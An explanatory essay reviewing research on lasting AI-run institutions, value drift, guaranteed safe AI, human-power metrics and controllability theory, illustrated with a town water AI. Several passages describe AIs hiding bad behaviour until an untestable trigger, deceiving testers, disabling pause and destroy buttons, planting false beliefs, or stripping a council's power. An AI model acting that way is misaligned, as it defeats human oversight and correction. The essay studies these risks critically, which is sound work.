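Even an AI that starts with the right goals has to keep learning, and learning could change what it wants. Error correction can't prevent this, because the change would come from the program running correctly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest comparing experienced AIs with fresh copies of the original. Suppose the town's AI has run the water supply for thirty years and now wants to close the irrigation canals for good. The institution could check the decision like this:

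1. It starts ten copies of the AI as it was on its first day.
2. It gives each copy the evidence for closing the canals, in a different order and with different summaries.
3. It lets the copies discuss the evidence and question the experienced AI.
4. If the copies reject the plan or can't agree, it investigates whether the experienced AI's goals have drifted.

The institution could use fewer resources to check less important work. It could frequently reset AIs that do routine jobs and assign supervisors to AIs that need years of experience. The supervisors would block dangerous actions without having to learn everything those AIs had learned. The institution could also test copies of its AIs in simulated emergencies and examine their internal computations.

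Comparing copies works well against random drift, because ten copies are unlikely to go wrong in the same way by chance, but much less well against a mistake that was there from the start. If the founders' AI never understood that salt could ruin the aquifer, all ten copies may approve the same disastrous pumping plan. Simulations can also miss problems. An AI could behave well in every test and still act against the institution when it saw an input the testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number.

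A fresh copy also has to learn about the present before it can judge it. After 900 years, that might mean learning 900 years of history, which would make the copy less fresh. The paper acknowledges that it can then be hard to tell drift from a sensible response to new facts. It suggests that if the checks still failed to settle a question, the institution could pick a safe but second-best option and avoid similar questions in future. A very cautious institution could halt philosophy and technological progress, so that nothing new ever tested its goals.

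### Preventing disruption

The institution would also need protection from everyone who didn't share its goals. The paper's main claim about long periods has the demanding condition that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the power to defend itself.

A sufficiently powerful agent could have loyal AIs do every job it depended on, so a strike or a mutiny couldn't bring it down. It could also afford to watch people. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so having an AI watch one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. Finnveden and colleagues cite past price declines by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Another decade like that would cut the annual cost to between $300 and $15,000.

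They doubt the institution would need to go that far. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons that could destroy it, forming a rival power, or leaving to settle space beyond its reach. It could still let citizens change its policies by voting.

The institution wouldn't need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its position for only ten years but uses them to secure the next twenty, then uses those to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such stages would keep the government in power for more than a million years, provided the chance of failure per year kept falling.

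### How long, and how sure?

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by giving up growth and new technology. To last billions of years, it would have to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable, and it might meet a stronger alien civilisation. Aliens aside, they think a trillion years of stability is more likely than not to be possible, and that their arguments support a probability of at least 20 per cent.

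They consider the arguments about storing goals and preventing disruption solid, but are less sure about alignment and drift. They don't claim to have ruled out every source of drift. Their disagreement with Ellen is narrower than it first appears, because he denies that anyone could validly guarantee long-term safety and they don't offer such a guarantee.

The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he objects that immortality doesn't make values stable. Cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values change, and software "rots" even though it never ages. Finnveden and colleagues have a good answer to the point about cities and nations, which, unlike an AI, can't consult a copy of themselves from the day they were founded. The software example is harder to answer, since an old program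 may fail because everything around it has changed, even if its own code is intact.

Hanson also doubts that one power would take over the world. This doubt does not affect the claim that lasting control is feasible, but it matters for MacAskill's 2025 essay, which argues that such control is reasonably likely to begin within our lifetimes.

### A single power or a guardian

In *What is a Singleton?*, Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a "singleton" as a world with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control the major features of its territory. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually and might then be permanently stable.

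A singleton is attractive because it can solve problems that separate powers can't. In an arms race, for example, every country may want to stop, but none can safely stop first. Assadi worries in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition will push the world into a state almost nobody would have chosen, as he thinks happened with the rise of agriculture. He writes that a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could in principle prevent this, so a singleton is not the only possible remedy.

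A benevolent singleton might do very little. Bostrom imagines a friendly superintelligence that people hardly notice, because it only enforces a few background conditions such as security. In the town, it might stop anyone from poisoning the reservoir but leave decisions about the canals to the council.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed a temporary guardian in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). His "AI Nanny" would be slightly more intelligent than people and have surveillance powers. In an article for IEET, he said it would keep things under control while people work out how to create superintelligence with a good outcome. According to *Nanny AI*, a short reference entry, the guardian would change its interpretation of its goals when people asked, and hand over control to another AI at a set time.

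A guardian that lasts thirty years needs much less stability than one that lasts a million. But it would have to step down when the time came, and designers don't know how to ensure that either. The entry also mentions Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making a safe AI Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel's guardian is also supposed to block any technology that would hinder it, so it might block a tool that let people correct it even if it resisted.

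### Stable aims and protected people

If an institution kept its aims for a million years, the people it serves would not necessarily be safe for that long, even if their safety was one of the aims.

Finnveden and colleagues consider an AI aligned with a goal if it is good at choosing actions that further the goal and fails only by accident. An aligned AI can therefore still fail a great deal. A hospital can stay devoted to its patients for a century and still lose those whom nobody knows how to cure. Similarly, the town's AI could stay aligned with the residents' goals while salt seeped into the part of the aquifer it could not sample.

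Many of the reasons to expect the institution to survive don't apply to people. The paper dismisses biological pandemics as a threat because AIs have no bodies to infect and wouldn't need people to keep their civilisation going. If dust from a huge asteroid impact blocked the sunlight for years, AIs could run on nuclear power, but people would also need food. If a city were destroyed, the institution could start again from copies stored elsewhere, but the people who lived there would be dead.

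An AI that cared about people would presumably stockpile food and develop vaccines, and it might do both very well. But it could fail at these tasks even if its goals lasted, so proving that its goals can last doesn't show that it would succeed.

The methods that protect the aims can also work against the people. To an AI with a fixed order to keep the reservoir at 70 per cent, a council that keeps changing its mind is a disturbance, like a drought. The AI could remove that disturbance by taking away the council's power. MacAskill describes a more troubling possibility, in which a future dictator might not need to spy on anyone because the regime could design citizens who would never want to rebel.

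A guardian whose aim was to keep the residents satisfied could take the same shortcut. Instead of improving the water, it could change the residents so that they no longer minded the taste of salt. Either change would reduce the measured error to zero. In a survey of related ideas, *What is lock-in* quotes Toby Ord's term "desired dystopia" for a world that people want but are badly mistaken to want.

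Finnveden and colleagues warn that a stable institution with badly chosen, inflexible values could be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. They also think some stability may be necessary to preserve basic rights or democracy. Their most promising suggestion is an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. The AI would then protect people's power to revise the institution's aims, which would be much closer to acting on someone's behalf than enforcing the founders' opinions forever.

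### Rivals, shocks and mistaken aims

The argument for very long control is strongest when nobody can challenge the controller. If the institution had serious rivals, it might have to drop its slow checks to keep up, or adopt more capable AI before understanding it. MacAskill thinks rivals could still coexist for a very long time if defence became much easier than attack, which he considers plausible between star systems. Two countries might also build AIs to enforce a treaty between them, if each could verify what the other's AIs would do.

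Removing rivals and other outside disturbances makes an institution's mistakes last longer, as well as its good policies. Bostrom points out that when one country adopts a ruinous economic system, other countries may overtake it, some of its people can leave, and those who stay can see that life is better elsewhere. None of this would help the inhabitants of a bad singleton. Hanson has a similar worry about MacAskill's own proposals to limit competition while people reflect on their values, since a central power strong enough to limit competition could also fix its values in place.

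Spreading into space would protect the institution from a disaster on Earth but create new dangers. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) argues that one of many independent groups across the galaxy would eventually set off something that could destroy them all, such as self-replicating machines, unless very effective government prevented it. Finnveden and colleagues would answer that every expedition could carry the same stable values. That might work, but a colony a hundred light years away would wait two centuries for a reply from Earth, so it would have to catch its own mistakes. Hanson also expects competition from aliens, but on a scale of billions of years, so this is no objection to the claim about millions of years.

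Mistaken aims would weaken the argument most, because stability can't correct them. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, compare reaching a nearly ideal future to sailing to an uninhabited island. Good navigation helps only if the ship is heading for the island. On a 1,000-kilometre voyage, a one-degree error puts the ship about 17 kilometres off course. A crew that keeps a lookout may still find the island, but a perfectly reliable autopilot that nobody can reset will miss it.

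In the same comparison, the crew can improve its chances by sending out small boats to explore. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could similarly maintain a variety of societies within its territory. If one of them found a better way to live, the others could benefit only if the founders had left the singleton free to change its aims.

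## The view that only limited conditions should be secured, with the rest left to people

Some researchers would have an AI secure only a few conditions and leave everything else to people. In the town, the AI might have to keep salt out of the aquifer and enough water in the reservoir to fight fires, while the council and the farmers continued to argue about the canals. These researchers disagree about which conditions the AI should secure. One group would list physical safety conditions and wants a mathematical guarantee that the AI will keep to them. Another would have the AI protect people's ability to decide what they want and get it, whatever it is.

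### Staying inside a safe set

Engineers already secure limited conditions in machines that would go wrong without constant correction, such as drones. Suppose x measures how far some quantity has strayed from its target, and any deviation grows by 10 per cent a minute. The controller can push x by up to 1 unit a minute in either direction, and disturbances can push it by up to 0.2. If u is the controller's push and w is the disturbance, then:

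next x = 1.1x + u + w

At x = 8, the deviation grows by 0.8 and the worst disturbance adds 0.2. A full push of −1 cancels both, so x stays at 8. At any smaller deviation, less than a full push is enough. The controller can therefore hold x between −8 and 8 as long as no disturbance exceeds 0.2. This range is a safe set, a region of states that a controller can keep a system inside despite all disturbances up to a stated size.

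At 8.1, a full push is no longer enough to offset the worst disturbance. Growth adds 0.81 and the disturbance adds 0.2, so x rises to 8.11 despite the push. If the disturbances stay at their worst, x passes 9 after 25 minutes and keeps rising faster. The controller might still recover, because real disturbances sometimes lower x. Above 12, it can't recover even if every disturbance helps.

For anyone who wants an AI to interfere as little as possible, the middle of the range matters more than the edge, because there the controller can let somebody else choose u. At x = 5, a full push in the wrong direction combined with the worst disturbance only takes x to 6.7, which leaves the controller time to recover. It can allow any choice of u until x reaches about 6.2. At 7, an outward push of more than 0.1 could take x past 8, so the controller would have to overrule it. At 8, the controller has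 to push back fully to be sure that x doesn't pass 8.

Engineers often express the rule for stepping in with a control barrier function. This is a function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside, so it measures the remaining margin. Here, h(x) = 8 − |x|. The controller allows any action that satisfies this inequality for every possible disturbance:

h(next x) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x)

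The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the margin that a single step may use up. Suppose γ is 0.5 and x is 6. The margin is 2, so at least 1 must remain after the next step, and the controller allows an outward push of at most 0.2. With γ set to 1, it would allow any push at that point and limit pushes only when x was nearer the edge. If the margin starts positive and the controller can always find an action that satisfies the inequality, x never leaves the safe set.

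The proof depends on the accuracy of its numbers. If disturbances could reach 0.5, the safe set would shrink to the range from −5 to 5, and a controller that had not intervened at 6 might already be too late to keep the system safe.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of powerful AI to provide guarantees of this general kind. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists to warn about AI. They define a guaranteed safe system as one with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, the verifier proves that the AI meets the specification or bounds the probability that it fails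 to. In the example above, the equation for the next x is the world model, keeping x within 8 of zero is the specification, and the arithmetic at the edge serves as the verifier.

Their case for proof starts from the weakness of testing. Evaluators examined ChatGPT in detail for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day. A deceptive AI might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Even if an AI doesn't deceive its testers, the results are weak evidence about the distant future, because the situations it faces will change, and a powerful AI will cause many of the changes itself. The paper draws a comparison with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent a decade.

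Dalrymple and colleagues require a model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification, preferably erring on the side of caution, but it can ignore the rest of the world. For an AI that designs medicines, the specification might limit how harmful its molecules can be. For a self-driving car, it might include traffic rules and the avoidance of injury. They rank possible specifications on a scale from 0, which means no specification, to 7, which means one that encodes everything people might want in every situation. Hand-written rules for a few properties are at level 3. Nobody knows how to write a level 7 specification, which would amount to comprehensive control.

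This view also requires a specification that the AI can satisfy completely. An AI that has to make a town as safe as possible can always find a use for another pump or camera. One that has to keep salt below a fixed concentration can finish the job, at least for the day, and its specification gives it no reason to do more.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things each person might do and proving that the specification holds for all of them, rather than predicting what each person will do. This fits the aim of leaving people alone, since the guarantee doesn't depend on anyone behaving as expected. In the equation, however, people's choices would be part of w, and a wider range for w means a smaller safe set. The town's AI could probably guarantee fresh groundwater whatever the farmers planted, but it couldn't if the range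 included every farmer drilling a deep well next to the sea.

### Proofs about the physical world

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that mathematical proofs are about symbols, not physical things. An engineer can prove that a pump in a model will never exceed a certain pressure, but the real pump may have a crack that the model leaves out. Dickson also argued that the worst dangers from AI involve systems too complex to model in enough detail, and that nobody could measure their starting conditions well enough for a proof to apply.

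Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They point out that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to tell whether a molecule was poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation. They also reply to the worry that the world is too complicated or chaotic to model accurately.

One reply is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee that is valid in the model holds in reality for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000 each month, this lower bound is about 97 per cent over 25 years and about 70 per cent over 300 years. The method is sensible when ε is known, as it can be for an aircraft part with millions of hours of flight data. There is no such record for the effects of an AI more capable than any before it, and an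 invented ε would make the guarantee look more precise than it was.

They also argue that an AI dangerous enough to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so world models accurate enough for safety must be possible too. Predictions of extremely capable machines, like I.J. Good's, would then support the case for verification. This inference is weak because an AI bent on harm needs only one plan that works, which it can adjust as it goes, while a safety proof has to cover every action the AI might take.

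Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down, so people can check them. If the safe set assumes disturbances of no more than 0.2, a measured disturbance of 0.3 should set off an alarm, even if x is still close to zero. Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to monitor the important parts of the model while the AI runs. This partly answers Dickson, because a proof about symbols is useful when someone keeps comparing the symbols with the pump. But the guarantee holds only as long as its assumptions do.

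Engineers have already produced guarantees like this for aircraft controllers and for robots that must avoid collisions, because they know those environments well or can restrict them. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the paper came out, has funded a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop tools for harder cases. The paper's examples are the world economy, fragile ecosystems and human users. Engineers may be unable to write accurate models of these by hand, so machine learning would have to generate the models and human experts would then audit them. An expert could plausibly audit a model of one town's aquifer, but it is much less clear that anyone could audit a model of the economy well enough to rely on a proof based on it.

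### Accepting a stated chance of failure

In *Out of Control*, Elija Perrier recommends stochastic control, a branch of control theory that treats noise and uncertainty as part of the system. A stochastic controller can be designed to keep a quantity within bounds with high probability, without a proof that it will never leave them. Perrier contrasts this with safety guarantees based purely on logical deduction. His position differs less from that of Dalrymple and colleagues than this contrast suggests, because they also accept bounds on probability.

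Perrier argues that much of current AI alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise. Perrier also objects that researchers work on everything from computer chips to government policy without a shared account of how their methods affect each other. To address this second problem, Perrier proposes an "Alignment Control Stack", which divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers, from physical hardware at the bottom, through training and behaviour, to society at the top. Each layer has its own measurements and means of control.

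A limited guarantee might be built up through the stack, one layer at a time. Engineers would keep a few quantities at one layer within known bounds, and those working on the next layer could rely on those bounds. For instance, a guarantee about what an AI says would have to allow for randomness in its answers and errors left over from training. If either is larger than expected, the guarantee that depends on it also fails.

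Perrier illustrates the idea with a toy model of two layers. Training changes the AI's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by a chosen amount plus some noise. The AI's score on a measure such as toxicity is a weighted sum of the parameters plus more noise. Standard control methods can then be used to calculate how to adjust the parameters to keep the score close to a target. This works because the toy model is linear, but the toxicity of a real language model isn't a weighted sum of its parameters. The example therefore shows what the mathematics would look like but doesn't give much reason to expect it to work on a real system.

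Most of *Out of Control* is also about people controlling AI. If the methods worked, the council could be more confident that the water AI would follow its specification, but the methods wouldn't show that the specification could be met in a long drought.

### Keeping people able to steer

Chin and colleagues focus on what people can still do rather than on what the AI does. They define control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them. They call whoever sets the goals an entity and whatever achieves them a system. In the town, the council is an entity, and its system includes the AI, the pumps and the engineers.

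They think an entity needs four things to be in control. It has to be able to set goals and change them later, so a council that could never revise the 70 per cent target wouldn't qualify. The entity's system needs a working feedback loop and the requisite variety to cope with events such as droughts and burst mains. The parts of the system must also have compatible goals. If the engineers earn bonuses for low electricity bills, they may switch off pumps that the council needs.

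None of this requires the council to direct the AI's every action. Chin and colleagues compare this kind of control to that of a shepherd who moves a flock with a dog and doesn't control each sheep. They say that any claim about control needs to specify who has it and at what level. A delivery company can lose control of a truck and still deliver the parcels in another one. Similarly, the council could give up control of individual pumps and still control the water supply. It could also lose control of the supply despite having a manual switch for every pump, if nobody knew any longer which pumps to turn on.

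The framework is also useful because it covers cases where people lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, an AI can flood a court with fake evidence until judges can't keep up. The court then lacks the variety it needs, even though nobody has taken it over.

Help from an AI can also make people less capable. Chin and colleagues cite three randomised trials in which participants worked on maths or reading problems with an AI assistant that the experimenters later removed without warning. People who had lost the assistant solved 57 per cent of fraction problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had one. The trials can't show what decades of reliance would do to a town, but they show a harm that a list of physical safety conditions would leave out. The AI could keep the water clean for thirty years while the council, still formally in charge, forgot how to manage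 it.

The authors advise giving AI more responsibility in small steps that people can reverse. Their example is Klarna, a payments company that slowed its hiring after an AI assistant took on work the company compared to that of 700 customer service agents. The assistant handled routine questions quickly, but service got much worse in unusual cases, and Klarna went back to hiring people. It could recover because customer service staff were still available. To have the same option, the town would have to go on training water engineers it didn't currently need.

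Since no system can counter every disturbance, Chin and colleagues aim for failures that people can recover from, as a stable reservoir recovers after a hot week. This goal is attractive for most of what a town does, but cases such as the aquifer still need firm limits because nobody can undo the damage.

A town that had learned to want only what its AI allowed could still meet their definition of control. They treat losing the ability to set goals in some area of life as a partial loss of control, but they offer no way to measure how many possible goals people have left.

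### Measuring human power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that an AI increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure this power, the AI considers many goals people might have and estimates how likely each person would be to succeed if they tried. It doesn't try to work out what anyone currently wants.

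For one person in a given situation, their formula is:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

Here, W is the person's power, g is a possible goal, and V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve g. The Σ means that the AI adds up the results for all possible goals. The estimate of V(g) allows for mistakes, missing information and other people's behaviour. The number ζ (zeta) is greater than 1 to favour dependable outcomes, and the experiment uses 2.

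Suppose a farmer can choose between a guaranteed crop of wheat and a guaranteed crop of beans. The farmer can achieve either goal with probability 1. The squares of these probabilities sum to 1² + 1² = 2, and log₂ 2 = 1, so the farmer has one bit of power, equivalent to one free yes-or-no choice. Now suppose the choice is between two fields. A coin toss determines whether the first produces wheat or beans, and another determines whether the second produces maize or barley. The farmer can now reach four outcomes, but each with a probability of only ½. The sum is 4 × (½)² = 1, and log₂ 1 = 0, so the farmer has no power by this measure. The AI could increase the farmer's power by making the harvests more predictable, even if it added no new crops.

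More options don't always increase the measure. People make mistakes when they have too many options, which lowers their chance of achieving any particular goal. The AI would therefore limit the number of options it offers, and offer more to people who are better at choosing.

To combine the power of different people, the AI takes the sum for each person, X, adds up the values of 1/X, and tries to keep the total low. If two residents have two certain options each, the total is ½ + ½ = 1. If one has a single option and the other has a million, the total is slightly above 1. No increase in the second resident's options can make up for leaving the first with only one. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly for this reason.

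The protection is weaker in a larger group. If three residents have two options each, the total is 1.5. If the AI then leaves one of them with a single option and gives the other two five options each, the total falls to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, which is an improvement by the formula. In a town of thousands, small gains for many people could easily outweigh the loss of one person's last remaining choice, so the residents would still need rights that the AI couldn't trade away.

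The AI also adds up people's power over time, giving less weight to the distant future. It maximises the result only "softly", choosing better actions more often but not always choosing the best. In Heitzig and Potham's experiment, an action with twice the long-run penalty of the only alternative would be chosen about one time in 33. They worry that their measure may miss some important part of power, and that an AI pursuing it single-mindedly could push the missing part to a terrible extreme. Soft maximisation reduces that risk, but one in 33 is a high error rate if the worse action would ruin an aquifer.

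They tested the idea in a small grid world with one simulated person and one robot. The person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door, and the robot didn't know which square it was. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, because opening the door gave the person access to more squares. This is encouraging, since nobody had programmed the robot to fetch keys. But with only one person in the grid, there were no conflicts of interest between people, and the person's power was easy to calculate.

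### When the AI protects its own usefulness

Heitzig and Potham also worked out what their AI would do in several simple situations, and some of the results are worrying. If it had a pause button and a destroy button, it would usually disable the destroy button, because a destroyed AI can't help anyone. If it estimated that it was very helpful, it might disable the pause button too. It might also give people false beliefs about others' behavior if those beliefs helped them achieve more. And if it did research, it could become more powerful than the people it was helping, because it might be the only one able to understand some of the findings.

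The paper says it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase people's total power. That defence depends on the AI's own estimate of how much it helps. The paper also warns that faulty training could give the AI a convenient but inaccurate world model, and so lead to "wishful thinking". An AI that overestimated its usefulness would be especially likely to disable the pause button, even though people would need to press it because of that mistake.

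As a partial remedy, they suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will one day start acting at random or working against human power. It would then have a reason to keep people from depending on it too heavily, which could encourage the town's AI to help train new water engineers. The size of that chance would matter a great deal, and whoever chose it would be deciding how much help to give up for the sake of independence.

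### The price of each approach

An AI that acts only when it can prove the action is safe will miss many opportunities to help. In a drought, a new well might save the harvest, but the AI would have to refuse to drill it if it couldn't rule out salt in the aquifer. Such an AI also protects only what its specification covers, and it can harm other things without breaking any rule. People also lose the freedom to leave the safe set, even if they understand the risk and want to take it.

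An AI that protects people's power can't promise good results. The residents might use their power to drain the reservoir for a golf course. In one situation Heitzig and Potham analyse, the AI asks a person to confirm a command before obeying it, particularly if the action is irreversible. In their simplest model, it asks twice if the human error rate is 10 per cent. It then obeys, because a person whose orders the AI never carried out would have no real choice. The AI would be more cautious about giving people the means to harm themselves, since the harm could leave them with less power later.

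If the council voted to pump past the point where salt starts to enter the aquifer, the AI with the safety specification would refuse. The AI that protects power would weigh the council's freedom to decide against the options that future residents would lose, and might go either way. A town could combine the approaches by letting the council do as it liked well inside the safe set and having the AI intervene only near the edge. Somebody would still have to decide where the edge is, and Dalrymple and colleagues say society should ideally set the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation. For society to still be setting that level a century later, people would have to be able to move the edge, and a guarantee can't protect them from moving it to the wrong place.

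### A short list can still require wide control

Securing a few conditions may require controlling far more than those conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions to AI safety won't be enough unless people adopt them worldwide, but they mostly leave the politics to others.

An AI can keep its own actions harmless without preventing harm by anyone else. An AI required only never to poison an aquifer can comply by being careful, but one required to ensure that nobody poisons it must also stop farmers, factories and vandals from doing so. Proving that one AI will never help design a deadly virus doesn't stop another company from building an AI that will. To guarantee a world without engineered pandemics, someone would have to monitor a great many laboratories and be able to intervene.

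The number of possible offenders greatly affects how much monitoring is needed to limit a risk. Ten factories that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year create a total risk of about 1 per cent, as do ten million people who each have a 1 in a billion chance. An inspector can visit all ten factories, but reducing the risk from ten million people might require monitoring all of them, much as the institution described by Finnveden and colleagues could.

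Worldwide protection doesn't always require this much control. Chin and colleagues give the example of the ozone layer. Scientists found it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and it has been gradually recovering. Nobody had to monitor what people did at home, because a limited number of companies made the chemicals and could switch to substitutes. Governments also had years to act, and a few violations of the ban couldn't destroy the whole ozone layer.

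A limited guarantee is most realistic when few people can break it and there is time to repair the damage. Advanced AI might meet these conditions while only a handful of companies can afford to build it. If costs fell until anyone with an ordinary computer could build it, the same guarantee would require controlling all those computers.

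## Which outcomes a controller can reach and observe

People who expect lasting control tend to assume that a clever enough AI would find a way to observe and affect anything that mattered. Ellen expects most of an AI's effects to stay out of its reach however clever it becomes. For simple systems, control theorists can work out exactly what a controller cannot do with its equipment, and their results give each side some support.

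### Kalman's test

Suppose reeds grow around the edge of the town's reservoir. Too many choke the shallows, and too few leave the herons nowhere to nest. Let x₁ be the water level and x₂ the amount of reeds, both as differences from normal. Every month the AI adds or releases an amount of water, u, and the two quantities change like this:

next x₁ = 0.9x₁ + u

next x₂ = 1.1x₂

Without any input, the water level moves a tenth of the way back to normal each month, while any surplus or shortage of reeds grows by a tenth. The second equation doesn't depend on the water, so the AI can't affect the reeds. A surplus of 10 units will grow to about 31 in a year, however capable the controller is.

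The engineer Rudolf Kalman found a test that exposes such gaps in systems of any size. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, describe it for a system with N quantities. A table of numbers, A, describes how the quantities affect each other, and another, B, describes where the inputs enter. The test uses the matrix:

[B, AB, A²B, …, Aᴺ⁻¹B]

In the reservoir, B is the direction in which this month's push moves the system, and AB is the direction in which last month's push has moved it by now. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns, and the system is controllable exactly when the rank is N. B is (1, 0) and AB is (0.9, 0). Both change only the water level, so the rank is 1 and the AI can't control both quantities.

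Now suppose that high water helps the reeds spread, so that the second equation becomes:

next x₂ = 0.2x₁ + 1.1x₂

AB is now (0.9, 0.2), which points in a different direction from (1, 0), so the rank is 2. This means the AI can bring the level and the reeds to any pair of values using only water. For example, if there are 10 surplus units of reeds and the level is normal, it can release 60.5 units of water this month and put back 54.45 the next. After two months, both are back to normal.

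A slower plan would need smaller releases and disrupt the reservoir less. But the system passes Kalman's test with either plan, because the test doesn't limit the size of the inputs or what happens to the fish in the meantime.

### Reaching a state is not keeping it

To hold the reeds steady, the AI needs next month's amount to equal this month's. The second equation then becomes x₂ = 0.2x₁ + 1.1x₂, which simplifies to:

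x₂ = −2x₁

The AI can reach every combination of water level and reeds, but it can hold only those that satisfy this equation. Suppose the residents want the water 5 units above normal for boating and the reeds at their normal amount for the herons. Starting from normal, the AI can give them this within a month by adding 5 units of water. If it then keeps the water there, the surplus of reeds is 1 unit after one month, 2.1 after two and 3.3 after three, and it keeps growing. At that water level, the AI can hold the reeds only at 10 units below normal, which is bad for the herons. Alternating between high and low water doesn't solve this, because the average level and average amount of reeds over any repeating cycle satisfy the same equation.

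Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, give the general rule that a single input may be enough to bring any number of quantities to chosen values, but holding them there takes at least as many independent inputs as there are quantities. The AI has one input and the residents have named two values, so by this rule it may be able to reach both values but cannot hold both.

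A second input would solve this. If a crew cut 1 unit of reeds a month, the AI could keep the water 5 units high and the reeds normal for as long as the crew kept working. Getting better at choosing u wouldn't help the AI, but it could give the residents everything they asked for if it thought of hiring a crew. Much of the disagreement about capable agents is about how often a problem can be solved by adding an input.

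### What the sensors can reveal

To test observability, engineers check which quantities affect the measurements, much as they test controllability by checking which quantities the inputs affect.

In the reservoir, the water affects the reeds but not the reverse. An AI that controls the reeds through the water, but measures only the water level, therefore learns nothing about the reeds, however long it watches. It could start from a guess about the reeds and calculate their growth from there, but an error of 1 unit in the guess would become about 3 units after a year and 97 after four.

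If the AI measures only the reeds, it can work out the water level from two readings in a row:

x₁ = (next x₂ − 1.1x₂) ÷ 0.2

Dividing by 0.2 multiplies any error by five, so if the later reading is wrong by 1 unit, the estimate of the water level is wrong by 5. Cowan and colleagues think engineers should worry more about whether a system only just passes the tests than about whether it passes. They warn that a feedback controller has very little margin for error in an almost unobservable or almost uncontrollable system, and the usual remedy is to add measurements or inputs.

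### From two quantities to whole networks

The world has far more than two quantities, and nobody knows most of the numbers that Kalman's test requires. Liu and colleagues did without those numbers by treating a system as a network of nodes, such as genes or people, with links showing only which nodes affect which. A network is structurally controllable if it passes Kalman's test for almost every possible strength of its links. They could calculate from the links alone the smallest number of "driver nodes" that need their own outside signal for someone to control the whole network.

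To control the networks through which genes regulate each other, someone would have to drive about 80 per cent of the nodes. Several social networks were among the easiest to control, although Liu and colleagues had thought they might be just as hard as biological networks, since people resist control. One driver was enough for a network of 77 people in a manufacturing company. On the technology website Slashdot, 4.5 per cent of the roughly 82,000 people in the network would have to be drivers, compared with 55 per cent on the review site Epinions. The drivers tended not to be the people with the most connections.

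Cowan and colleagues accept the mathematics behind these numbers but object to the model's assumption that a node keeps its value forever unless another node or an outside signal changes it. Real nodes usually change by themselves. Animals die, proteins break down, and nerve cells return to their resting state. So the numbers don't show, as they seem to, that an AI could run a company by influencing one carefully chosen employee.

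If two farms share a single gate and their fields lose water at the same rate, the AI controlling the gate can't treat them differently. But suppose one field loses half its water each day and the other loses a tenth. If the AI floods both with 10 units and waits a day, the first has 5 units left and the second has 9, so the AI can use timing to make their water levels differ. It still can't hold the fields at whatever levels it likes, because a steady flow always leaves the second with five times as much water as the first. It also can't leave the first field wetter than the second unless it can take water out. Kalman's test doesn't detect this last limit because it allows negative flows.

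Cowan and colleagues prove that if each node is modelled realistically, a single signal is enough for structural control of practically any network, although it may have to enter at several nodes. They call this conclusion unreasonable and impractical for real networks, and use it to argue that counting driver nodes is the wrong way to measure how hard a network is to control. They seem right, since changing one assumption can reduce the answer from 80 per cent of the nodes to a single signal. A method this sensitive to its assumptions isn't much help in deciding what an AI could do to a society.

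### The effort that control takes

A better measure is how large an input the controller needs. Suppose an AI subsidizes the first business in a chain of ten to influence the last, and each business passes on half of any change to the next. To change the last by 1 unit, the AI has to change the first by 512. With twenty businesses, it has to change the first by 524,288. The chain passes Kalman's test at any length, but the change required at the first business doubles with each business added, so the AI will soon run out of money.

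This is essentially an example from *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013), which measures effort as "control energy", the sum of the squares of all the inputs. For the ten businesses, it is 512², or about 262,000. These figures are for the plan that takes the least effort, so an AI can't reduce them by planning better.

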